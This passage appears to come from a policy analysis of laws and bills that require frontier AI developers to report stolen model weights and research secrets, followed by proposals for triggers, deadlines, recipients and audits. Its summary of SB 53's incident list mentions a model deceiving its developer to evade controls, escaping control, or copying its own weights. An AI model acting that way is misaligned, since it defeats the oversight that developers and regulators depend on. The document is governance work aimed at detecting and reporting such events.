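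A report might leak, however. If reporting raised the chance of the theft becoming public from 20% to 25%, it would add $25 million to the expected cost, and the break-even penalty would be $175 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might accept a duty to tell an agency yet resist a duty to tell the public.

Confidential reports put less public pressure on companies to improve their security, and everyone else has to rely on the agency to warn them. The Justice Department knew about the F5 theft at least 33 days before the public did, and F5's customers were exposed in the meantime.

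## Whom a frontier developer would have to tell today

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for frontier developers that mentions stolen weights, but all three laws require a developer to report a theft only if it has killed or injured someone. A voluntary European code sets a broader reporting standard, though its wording is open to interpretation. Stock market rules could also force a listed company to tell its investors. Two bills in Congress would require a report even if nobody was hurt.

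### California's injury condition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect the following January. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report every "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines this as any of four events:

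- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a model helps make a weapon, commits a serious crime unsupervised or escapes control
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
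- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A developer therefore has to report a deceptive model before it harms anyone if there is evidence of increased risk, but such evidence does not require it to report a stolen model, even if the thief is a hostile state's weapons laboratory.

The injury also has to result from the theft, so the developer has to report only if it learns what the thief did with the model. If an intelligence service used a stolen model to design a poison, for example, the developer would have to learn that the poison had hurt someone, that an AI model had helped design it, and that the model was its own. It would probably learn none of this if the thief ran the model in secret, so it might never have to report the theft, even if people died.

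SB 53 also requires a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this excludes a theft that is about to cause deaths but has not yet hurt anyone, because such a theft is not yet a "critical safety incident".

A theft by an AI agent might be reportable even if nobody was injured. The definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by an unsupervised frontier model, and property can be intangible. A lawyer could argue that an agent that copied weights worth more than $1 billion had caused a loss of more than $1 billion. The developer could reply that it still had the weights and had lost only exclusive control of them. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws make the lawyer's argument harder because they don't count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property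 damage.

When the duty applies, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The report is exempt from public-records requests, though the office and the state's attorney general may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but without naming the companies, so the public might see only an anonymous entry even if a stolen model hurt someone.

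### New York and Illinois copy the condition

New York's original law went further. The RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, required a developer to report a theft of weights to the state within 72 hours if the theft provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. A company could have argued that a particular theft didn't raise the risk, but that would have been difficult to argue if a foreign intelligence service had obtained a leading model.

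In March 2026 New York replaced that text. The new version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats California's clause on weights word for word, including the injury condition. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, still within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. A theft counts as such an incident only if it has hurt someone, so the 72 hours don't start until the developer has good reason to believe that it has.

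A single definition is easier for companies that operate in both states to follow, which may be the main reason for the change. Industry pressure may also have contributed. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York dropped an audit requirement from the same law after months of negotiations in which companies had heavy influence, but it does not link that influence to the clause on weights.

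Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same clause on weights, which does not require a developer to report stolen weights until someone is hurt. The developer must then report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the three states have created a national standard in practice, since developers offer their models everywhere.

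Illinois is the only one of the three that requires an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether a large developer has followed the part of the law on safety plans, which covers securing unreleased weights and responding to incidents. Incident reporting is in another part, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company has reported every theft. An auditor with access to unredacted records might still come across a theft. The company must publish the audit report but can remove details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity.

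### Fines, false statements and staff who speak up

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines apply only to large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, though smaller companies that train frontier models also have to report incidents.

These fines are probably too small to change whether a company reports a theft. In the earlier example of a confidential report, the penalty had to exceed $50 million to make reporting cheaper than silence. With a maximum fine of $1 million and the same 20% chance that the theft surfaces, the expected fine for staying silent is $200,000. Even if the states removed the injury condition, a company that cared only about money would have little reason to comply.

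All three state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A company hiding a theft could lawfully refuse to comment on rumours of it, but flatly denying it might break the law. The company must also publish a report on the risks of its next model when it releases it, and could not safely describe its security as intact in that report.

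Staff may be able to tell the authorities even when the company doesn't have to. Illinois protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and who report reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee might reasonably believe this about a stolen model that can help make biological weapons. California also has a channel for such reports, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

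### Voluntary promises

Most of the developers' voluntary promises are about protecting weights, not about telling anyone when that protection fails. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies promised the White House, among other things, to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the companies on public evidence that they had kept these promises. The average score for weight security was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company could be secure and still score zero if it had published no evidence. But a company that doesn't describe its ordinary precautions seems unlikely to volunteer news of a theft.

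The state laws can turn some promises into legal duties. Large developers in California must publish a safety plan, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework", and follow it. The plan must describe how the company secures unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer wrote in its plan that it would tell the federal government about any theft of weights within three days, California could fine it if it didn't. New York will have the same power from January 2027, and Illinois from 2028. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

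### Europe's five-day limit

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They must do this "without undue delay", according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, sets the deadlines in days. Companies can choose to sign the code and follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

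The code, as published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

The first report covers what the company knows about the dates of the incident, the harm and the chain of events, and how it is responding. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to act legal,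 the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

It is less clear that a theft on its own counts as a "serious incident". Under the Act's definition, which DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) quotes, an incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
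- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Copying a file does not obviously cause any of these. Under the code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict, so a company could argue that it had no serious incident to report. The five-day rule also applies when the "involvement" of the company's model led to the breach. That wording fits a model that copies its own weights better than an employee who takes them on a drive. A company might even classify a theft that has not yet hurt anyone as a near miss, which the code defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not.

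There are good replies to each point. The glossary defines exfiltration as access or transfer by the model itself "and/or an unauthorised actor", so the drafters clearly meant to include human thieves. Naming weight exfiltration as a breach would achieve little if a company had to report it only when it also caused a death or a blackout. Losing exclusive control of a model that was very expensive to train might also count as serious harm to property. A signatory would be wise to report a theft within five days, but it would have a reasonable legal argument for not reporting it.

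*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but that chapter contains the reporting rule. No Chinese developer signed. Meta refused, complaining that the code restricts innovation, though it still has to obey the Act (Euronews, 2025). Meta is therefore not bound by the code's five-day limit, and it can rely on the Act's narrower definition without having to account for the code's mention of weights.

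The Act allows the Commission to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, 3% would be €1.5 billion, far more than any American state could impose. But the fine is for breaking the Act, so the Commission would first have to show that the theft was a serious incident.

### The bills in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill uses California's list of critical safety incidents but removes the injury condition from the items on stolen weights and loss of control. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if the intruder copied nothing.

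Once the developer reasonably believed that an incident had occurred, it would have 72 hours to send a confidential report to a new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department. State attorneys general could also ask for the reports. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, and smaller frontier developers would also be liable for penalties.

Daily penalties make it expensive to hide a theft for long. In the example of a confidential report, the penalties would reach $50 million after about 50 days, at which point reporting becomes cheaper. If a company hid a theft for 14 months, as long as OpenAI hid the breach of its staff forum, the maximum penalty would be about $425 million.

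According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would also prohibit states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for incident reporting, among other matters, and is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. For stolen weights, this would be a good trade for the public, because the state laws require no report until someone is hurt.

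US Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a narrower law in June. His *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Secretary once they knew, or reasonably believed, that someone had stolen weights or gained unauthorised access to them. They would also have to report a failed attempt if they judged that it had a credible prospect of success. The penalty could reach $2 million a day.

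Moran's bill would do more to protect companies that report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments could not use it to regulate the company, except to enforce the reporting duty. The report would also be exempt from public-records laws. However, the Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. If each of them independently had a 1% chance of leaking the news, the chance of a leak would be about 10%.

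In October 2026 Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on this point was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

| Text | Does theft count if nobody is hurt? | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
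| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from 1 January 2027 |
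| EU code of practice | Probably | 5 days | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | Published; voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | 72 hours | Commerce under secretary | $1 million per violation per day | Bill |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | 7 days | Commerce Secretary | $2 million per day | Bill |

Neither bill will help soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Even if Congress passed either bill in December, the government would have 180 days to set up the FRONTIER Act's reporting channel or to decide which developers the AI Incident Reporting Act covers.

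### Developers with shareholders to tell

Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are listed on American stock exchanges, and Anthropic joined them on 19 November 2026. The SEC's four-day rule on material incidents applies to all five, but not to a developer without listed shares.

Anthropic would find it harder than Alphabet to decide that the theft of its best model was not material, because it sells little besides its models, while Alphabet also has income from advertising. Listed companies also have to describe their main risks to investors, but a general warning that hackers might steal their technology does not reveal whether a theft has already happened.

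### Weights stolen on 1 February 2027

Suppose a large American developer confirms on the morning of Monday 1 February 2027 that someone has copied the weights of its best model. Nobody has been hurt, and neither federal bill has become law. The table shows whom the company would have to tell, including under general laws on data breaches and essential services.

| Recipient | Must the company tell them? | Deadline | What the public would see |
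|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No | None | Nothing |
| FBI | No | None | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Probably, if it signed the code | Saturday 6 February | Nothing |
| European cybersecurity authority | If it is a cloud provider or similar business and the weights are its trade secret | Early warning by Tuesday 2 February, fuller notice by Thursday 4 February | Usually nothing |
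| European data protection authority | If the model would reveal personal data and people are at risk | Thursday 4 February | Nothing, unless the company has to warn those people |
| Pentagon | If the theft affected protected defence information or the systems that hold it | Thursday 4 February | Nothing |
| Investors | If it is listed and judges the theft material | Friday 5 February, if it decides on the Monday | A public filing |

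Some of these deadlines could fall earlier. The code's five days begin once a signatory suspects a breach "with reasonable likelihood", so a company that strongly suspected one on the previous Wednesday would have to report by Monday.

The deadline for telling investors could easily fall later. If the company took until Friday 12 February to decide that the theft was material, it would have until Friday 19 February to file, because Monday 15 February is a public holiday. The Justice Department could then delay the filing, as it did for F5. In the filing, the company might describe the theft in a few careful sentences, without naming the model or the suspected thief.

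Whom a developer would have to tell depends heavily on which company's weights were stolen. Anthropic is listed and signed the code, so it would probably have to tell both the AI Office and its investors. Meta is listed but did not sign, so it might have to tell only its investors. A signatory without listed shares might have to tell only the AI Office, and the public would then see no disclosure. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also run large cloud businesses, so they might have to warn a European authority by Tuesday, before their own government had a right to know.

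New York's original law would probably have required a report by Thursday 4 February. The FRONTIER Act would set the same deadline, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would allow until Monday 8 February. In each case an American authority would have learned of the theft within a week.

Under current state laws, it could be months before a developer has to report a theft. Suppose that on Monday 3 May the developer learns that criminals have used its stolen model to make a poison that put someone in hospital. The theft is now a critical safety incident. The developer has to tell New York and Illinois by Thursday 6 May and California by Tuesday 18 May. If more people are in imminent danger, it must alert the police or another suitable authority by Tuesday 4 May. By then the thief has had the model for at least three months.

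### The same Monday, with a research secret

Suppose the company confirms on 1 February that an employee has given a rival its unpublished training methods, but no weights. The three state laws do not apply, because their clauses on theft mention only model weights. The FRONTIER Act would not apply either. The AI Incident Reporting Act defines weights more broadly, to include other "internal artifacts" that are sufficient to reproduce a model. That definition might cover a complete set of training code and data, but not an idea alone.

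The EU's code probably doesn't cover the secret either. Its definition of exfiltration includes the "associated assets" of a model in secure storage, which might mean some files kept with the weights but probably not a method that an employee remembers. A cloud business might have to send a European authority an early warning by Tuesday 2 February, since the rules for such businesses cover trade secrets of every kind. A listed company would have to tell investors if it judged the loss material, but it could dismiss the loss of a method as immaterial more easily than the loss of weights, because one stolen method is hard to value and the company can still use it.

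The theft from OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 was a loss of this kind. If a similar theft happened in February 2027, no American law written for AI would require OpenAI to tell anyone. The public would most likely learn of it from a journalist, as it did the first time, or from prosecutors, as in Linwei Ding's case.

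## How to draft a disclosure duty for weights and research secrets

### The trigger

A legislature that wants to learn of stolen weights before a thief uses them to hurt someone must first decide which event triggers the duty to report. The trigger could be harm, as in California, New York and Illinois, or proof of a theft. An earlier trigger could be a reasonable suspicion of theft or any unauthorised access to the weights.

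Requiring a report only after a theft causes harm keeps the number of reports low, but by then the authorities have lost their best chance to prepare. Requiring one once a theft is confirmed gives them earlier warning and spares companies from reporting thefts that never happened. But usually only the company's own investigators can confirm a theft, so the company can decide when its duty begins. Some thefts will never be confirmed. If a spy has deleted the logs, investigators may find only an unexplained read of the weight files and a rise in outgoing traffic.

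The two House bills, Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act and Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, require only a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred before a company must report it. A company's lawyers could still take "belief" to mean that a theft is more likely than not, which would excuse a company that put the chance at 40% from reporting.

"Reasonable grounds to suspect" would set a lower threshold, which makes sense for a confidential report. If a false report wastes $1 million worth of time and an early warning of a real theft prevents $100 million of harm, a report is worthwhile whenever the chance of a theft exceeds 1%. Both sums are guesses, but waiting for a 50% chance would make sense only if an early warning prevented no more than $2 million of harm.

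The FRONTIER Act's main trigger for disclosure about weights is unauthorised access, which is often easier to establish than copying. That trigger alone would miss an employee who is allowed to open the files and then takes them, so the bill also lists exfiltration. Neither term clearly covers someone who uses a restricted model without gaining access to its weights.

Near misses are more contentious. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* grades reporting systems partly on whether they cover near misses. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would require companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report credible evidence of attempts to steal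 weights, and even of serious weaknesses that could allow a theft.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite position. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum asks for precise definitions tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm, and would generally keep the sharing of near misses voluntary. It argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials overlook the serious ones.

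How many false alarms officials receive depends on how much checking a company can do before it must report. Suppose ten developers each have an alarm that goes off falsely ten times a day. If they had to report every alarm, officials would receive 36,500 reports a year. If staff could explain 99% of the alarms within three days and had to report only the rest, officials would receive 365 a year, or one a day, which a small office could handle. Moran's bill also sensibly requires developers to report a serious near miss only if something other than their own safeguards prevented the harm.

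### The clock

The disclosure deadline should run from when anyone on the security staff has reasonable grounds to suspect a theft, and new facts should not reset it. A deadline that ran from the theft itself could expire before the company knew anything. Senior managers may also learn of a problem much later than their staff. In 2026, OpenAI's responders and an internal team knew about its agents' message board weeks before the leaders responsible for incidents understood it. If the deadline ran only from when senior managers knew, a company could gain time by passing bad news up slowly.

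The Forum warns that reports will be unreliable if companies must find the cause and measure the damage by a short deadline. That is a good argument against demanding a full account in three days, but not much of one against demanding a first notice. Gillibrand's bill calls for a first report within 72 hours, limited to what the company knows by then, with updates as it learns more. Moran's bill would also have to allow incomplete first reports.

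A short deadline can sometimes interrupt a theft. At ten megabits per second, a one-terabyte model takes 9.3 days to copy. An agency that heard within 24 hours could help while the thief had about a tenth of the file. After seven days, the thief would have three-quarters of it. According to PYMNTS, Moran calls his bill an early-warning mechanism, but its seven-day deadline is slow for that purpose, though the bill would require faster reports of imminent dangers. At a gigabit per second, no deadline is short enough to stop the theft, but a fast report can still warn other possible victims and help save evidence before someone deletes it. Seventy-two hours seems a fair compromise, partly because security teams already work to that deadline under other laws.

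### The recipients

Different recipients can do different things with the news, so they do not all need it at once.

| Recipient | What it could do | When it should hear |
|---|---|---|
| Security agency | Identify the thief, check whether the intruder is still inside | Within 72 hours |
| Regulator | Enforce the duty, prepare for misuse of the model | Within 72 hours, through the same report |
| Cloud host | Save its own logs, close the thief's route | At once, unless its staff are suspects |
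| Other developers | Search for the same intruder | Within days, without the victim's name |
| Allied governments | Look for the stolen copy, warn their own companies | When the security agency decides |
| The public | Judge the company and its regulators | After the intruder is out |

American politicians disagree about which department should receive reports first. Both House bills would send them to the Commerce Department. Gillibrand's proposal would send them to the Pentagon, which would pass each one to six named offices, including the AI security centre of the National Security Agency (NSA). A bill described by Rep. Lieu's office would send reports to the Department of Homeland Security. A company covered by all of these could spend its first three days filling in forms, so one office should receive the report and distribute it to the others.

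The NSA is the best candidate for the technical work. A law of December 2025, summarised in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), already requires its director to write guidance on defending AI against theft by foreign states. The NSA is also better able than Commerce to recognise a foreign intelligence service. But it is secretive and part of the Pentagon, so it would be a poor choice to enforce the disclosure duty or inform the public.

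Commerce has the opposite problem, because a developer might hesitate to report a theft to a department that could respond by shutting down its model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes how the Trump administration used export controls in June to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Representative Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor. Moran's bill addresses this reluctance by limiting how regulators can use a report, though officials could still act on it to prevent a danger.

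Members of the Forum already share information about threats, including likely attackers and their methods, under an agreement they signed in March 2025. The Forum says this has led to concrete security improvements. US law has protected companies that exchange such information from lawsuits and antitrust claims, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that Congress had extended that protection only until the end of September 2026. A new disclosure duty should not depend on that law, because it keeps expiring.

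The Forum also wants sharing information not to trigger a duty to report, because companies would share less if it did. This is reasonable for a developer that hears about a theft from another company. But a developer that tells the Forum its own weights or research secrets were stolen already had a duty to report as soon as it suspected the theft. A broad exemption would let it tell five competitors without telling any government.

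### Contents of the first report

The FRONTIER Act requires companies to report only the date of the event, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and anything the Commerce under secretary later adds by regulation. Moran's bill adds the suspected attacker and the weakness they used. Gillibrand's goes further and requires the company to report which model the incident affected, whether the intruder reached weights, training data or source code, what the company has done about it, and which other agencies it has told.

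None of the three explicitly asks for several facts that would help most after a copying:

- how much data left, and whether the transfer has stopped
- addresses, account names and file traces that other companies could search for
- which outside hosts hold the same weights
- how far back the logs go
- whether the company noticed the theft itself or heard of it from an outsider

The company should answer "unknown" when it does not know the answer. Lieu's bill would also require the company to preserve forensic records, including the weights and records of the system's activity, because routine deletion or a hurried clean-up can destroy evidence before investigators arrive.

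### Secrecy and public notice

A spy who got hold of a collection of these reports could learn which developers are weak and which thefts nobody has noticed. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' security plans, though CISA found no evidence that they took any. The FRONTIER Act limits access to officials with a specific need to know, but it also lets every state attorney general opt in to receive reports, which could put copies in 50 more offices. It would be safer to notify states that a report exists and let them read it at the federal office. Officials could also leave the most sensitive technical evidence with the company.

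Disclosing a theft early can help a thief who is still inside the network, but it tells very little to one who has finished and left. The public notice should therefore wait until the company has removed the intruder, up to a fixed limit. A limit of 180 days would leave time for an investigation, and officials could extend it only by giving Congress written reasons. A year would be too long, given how quickly freely available models catch up.

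The FRONTIER Act instead provides for anonymous, combined figures in a yearly report to Congress and the President, starting by January 2028. This protects the companies better, but it gives customers and investors no reason to prefer the careful ones. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers might also be able to guess which company an anonymous entry described. The yearly figures would still show whether anyone was using the system.

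### Protection, fines and small firms

Aviation offers a precedent for protecting those who report. If an American pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it to a NASA-run programme within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. Moran's bill gives AI developers a narrower protection, because a claimant could still sue over the theft using evidence from outside the report. The narrower protection seems better for weights, because a company that guarded its weights badly should not escape responsibility just by reporting the theft on time.

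Both House bills allow fines for each day of delay, which can give a company that has missed the deadline a reason to stay silent. Suppose the fine is $1 million a day and a company has kept quiet for 100 days. Coming forward could cost it $100 million. If it stays silent for the rest of the year and has a 20% chance of being caught at the end, its expected fine is 0.2 × $365 million, or $73 million. The law should cap the fine for a company that reports late but before anyone asks, and keep the full daily fine for one that officials or journalists expose. Moran's bill partly allows this by having the Commerce Secretary consider good faith.

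Small developers will object to the burden. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, as saying that developers should not all face the same regulation. The bill would require anyone who trains a frontier model to report incidents, but would require annual audits only for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. This division is sensible because a model stolen from a small developer is just as dangerous, and a first report takes hours, whereas audits and tests take months.

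### Vendors and hosts

A developer cannot report a theft from a host's machines until the host tells it. Notion, for example, said it heard about the Fireworks breach 27 days after Fireworks noticed it. Moran's bill covers companies that train or substantially modify a model, so it would not cover a cloud provider that only runs models. Hosts and vendors should have to tell the developer within 24 hours of suspecting that someone has accessed its weights, and save their logs. If they suspect the developer's own staff, they should be able to report directly to the government instead.

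Cloud providers could object that they have thousands of customers and often do not know which files are model weights. A developer can solve this by telling each provider in advance where its weights are stored, though it would then have to trust the provider with that information.

### Why a duty to report can reward not looking

All of these deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a company can avoid them by knowing less. A short calculation shows when this would be tempting. Let *t* be the yearly chance of a theft, *d*₀ and *d*₁ the chances of noticing it without and with better monitoring, *B* the benefit of noticing, and *R* the extra cost of having to report. The monitoring is then worth

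*t*(*d*₁ − *d*₀)(*B* − *R*)

a year to the company. Suppose a theft has a 2% chance of happening, monitoring raises the chance of noticing from 50% to 90%, and noticing saves the company $500 million, mostly by stopping the thief from returning for the next model. With no duty to report, the monitoring is worth $4 million a year. A confidential report that costs $35 million, including the risk of a leak, reduces this to $3.7 million. An immediate public announcement that costs $400 million more than ignorance reduces it to $800,000.

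Judging by these invented figures, confidentiality removes most of a company's incentive not to look for thefts. A bigger fine for hiding a theft does not remove the rest, because the fine would not apply to a company that never noticed the theft.

One remedy is to treat the company as knowing what it should have known. US health-privacy rules do this by counting a breach as discovered on the first day that reasonable diligence would have revealed it. For weights, however, people would disagree about whether reasonable diligence could have detected a theft by a foreign intelligence service. The law would be clearer if it listed the records a company must keep and counted the disclosure deadline from the day those records gave grounds for suspicion.

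The list of required logs could be short: every copy of the weights, every account that reads them, and the amount of data leaving each network that holds them. Google took 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's main theft, a period that three years of records would have covered and 90 days would not. A fine for missing logs is easier to impose than a fine for concealment, because an inspector can far more easily check whether a log exists than establish what a manager knew. But Google had the records of Ding's uploads all along, so a law also needs a way to test whether companies review their logs.

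### Staged thefts

Testers who stage a theft should use a harmless file that is as large as the real weights and kept in the same protected store. They should record whether anyone noticed the theft and whether anyone told the managers. Only a few people at the company should know about the test beforehand.

The government could test reporting at the same time. Officials would keep a sealed record of the test and see whether the company reported a suspected theft before its deadline. A company that noticed the copying but chose not to report it would fail. The test would therefore check both detection and honesty, while most other checks cover only one of them.

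A few tests can expose a bad detection system but cannot prove that a system is good. A company that would miss half of all thefts has only a 6% chance of catching all four simulated thefts in a year of quarterly tests. One that would miss a fifth has a 41% chance. To show with 95% confidence that a company misses fewer than one in ten, testers would need 29 successes in a row, which would take more than seven years at that rate. The tests also cover only the methods the testers try, so they may show little about theft through a bribed employee at a cloud provider or a device hidden in a chip.

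In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of how seven US industries enforce security standards, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe four options. The strictest includes independent government penetration tests, and they expect it to give the most security and impose the heaviest costs. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked standards for top-level attack testing second among the most cost-effective steps, though some of its authors work for a company that sells such tests. Government testers would avoid that conflict of interest, but developers might not want them exploring company networks.

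### Audits and signed statements

More simply, an auditor can compare the company's internal list of security incidents with the reports it sent. Discussing the Illinois law, Bullock warns that auditors whom developers choose and pay will compete to cause the least trouble. He prefers federal licensing with rules on conflicts of interest. The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that assess the very largest developers. For the annual audits of the wider group of developers, it would forbid shared financial interests and payment that depends on the result, but the developer would still choose the auditor. A regulator could assign auditors instead if there were enough qualified firms.

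Moran's bill would let the Commerce Secretary inspect records, issue subpoenas and question people under oath. The FRONTIER Act's section on incident reports gives officials none of these powers, so they might have to rely on the company to explain a vague report.

The duty could also require companies to send a signed statement every quarter that they know of no unreported theft. Since 2002, chief executives of American listed companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. An executive who had to sign a similar statement about theft would ask questions first, and the company would find it harder to claim later that nobody had decided to stay silent.

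However, if executives only have to state what they know, those who have not asked whether anything was stolen can sign most easily. Executives should therefore also state which data stores the company monitored, how far back its logs went and how many suspicious reads remained unexplained. Someone still has to check these statements, because people can sign false ones. For example, Ding was preparing to leave with Google's files when he signed a statement that he had deleted them.

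### Staff who speak up

Employees are often the only people outside management who know that a company has hidden a theft. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research organisation, explains that California protects any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken the law and reports it to the government. Failing to report a critical safety incident breaks the law, but a theft counts as such an incident only if it causes injury or death. An employee who reveals a theft that has hurt nobody is therefore not reporting a violation.

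The employee would then have to rely on SB 53's separate protection for reports of catastrophic risk. That protection covers only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, and LawAI says it is unclear which employees this includes. The danger must also meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. An engineer who has just found a suspicious transfer is unlikely to know whether the thief could cause that much harm.

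SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, update the employee each month on what they are doing about the concern, and brief the board every quarter. These requirements help if the board doesn't know about a breach, but OpenAI's board already knew about the forum breach. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can sue for damages.

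SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, even though developers often hire them for safety testing and one worked with the group that got into Mythos. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that including contractors would improve accountability but could require new reporting channels and legal arrangements. For stolen weights, the added burden seems modest, since a vendor's employee could report through the government's own channel.

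Bullock criticises an earlier version of the federal bill for protecting only people who report lawbreaking, and prefers a proposal from Senator Chuck Grassley that would also protect people who report substantial and specific dangers. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no section on whistleblowers. The bill would still help whistleblowers indirectly, because once federal law required companies to report stolen weights, hiding a theft would be illegal and California's existing law would protect an employee who revealed it.

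### A separate rule for research secrets

A weight file is easy to identify, but a research secret may be anything from a complete training recipe to a remark about a failed experiment. A developer could not keep up with a duty to report every loss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave companies to decide which secrets deserve protection by weighing their value and potential for misuse against the burden of guarding them. A law could build on that by requiring each developer to keep a private register of its most important secrets and to report a loss only when the secret is on the register.

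The developer would be tempted to leave things off. To discourage this, the law could require it to register anything it restricts to a small group of staff or describes to its board as a major advantage. It could also set a test of value. At the average pace of progress, which halves the computing power needed about every eight months, a method worth *m* months saves a share of

1 − 2^(−*m*/8)

of the computing power. Three months of progress corresponds to a saving of about 23%. A developer could have to register any unpublished method that saves at least that much, along with any that makes dangerous abilities much easier to build. The calculation would be rough, because methods interact and a saving at one company may not carry over to another.

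Reporting every departing employee would be useless and unfair. A company with 5,000 staff that loses a tenth of them each year would send 500 reports, nearly all about people who had done nothing wrong. A departure should be reported only if there is also evidence that the employee took weights or secrets, such as copying registered documents to a personal account, secretly working for a competitor or passing information to a foreign government. What an employee remembers should not count as taking. Ding's case would qualify because he uploaded files and concealed his work for two Chinese companies.

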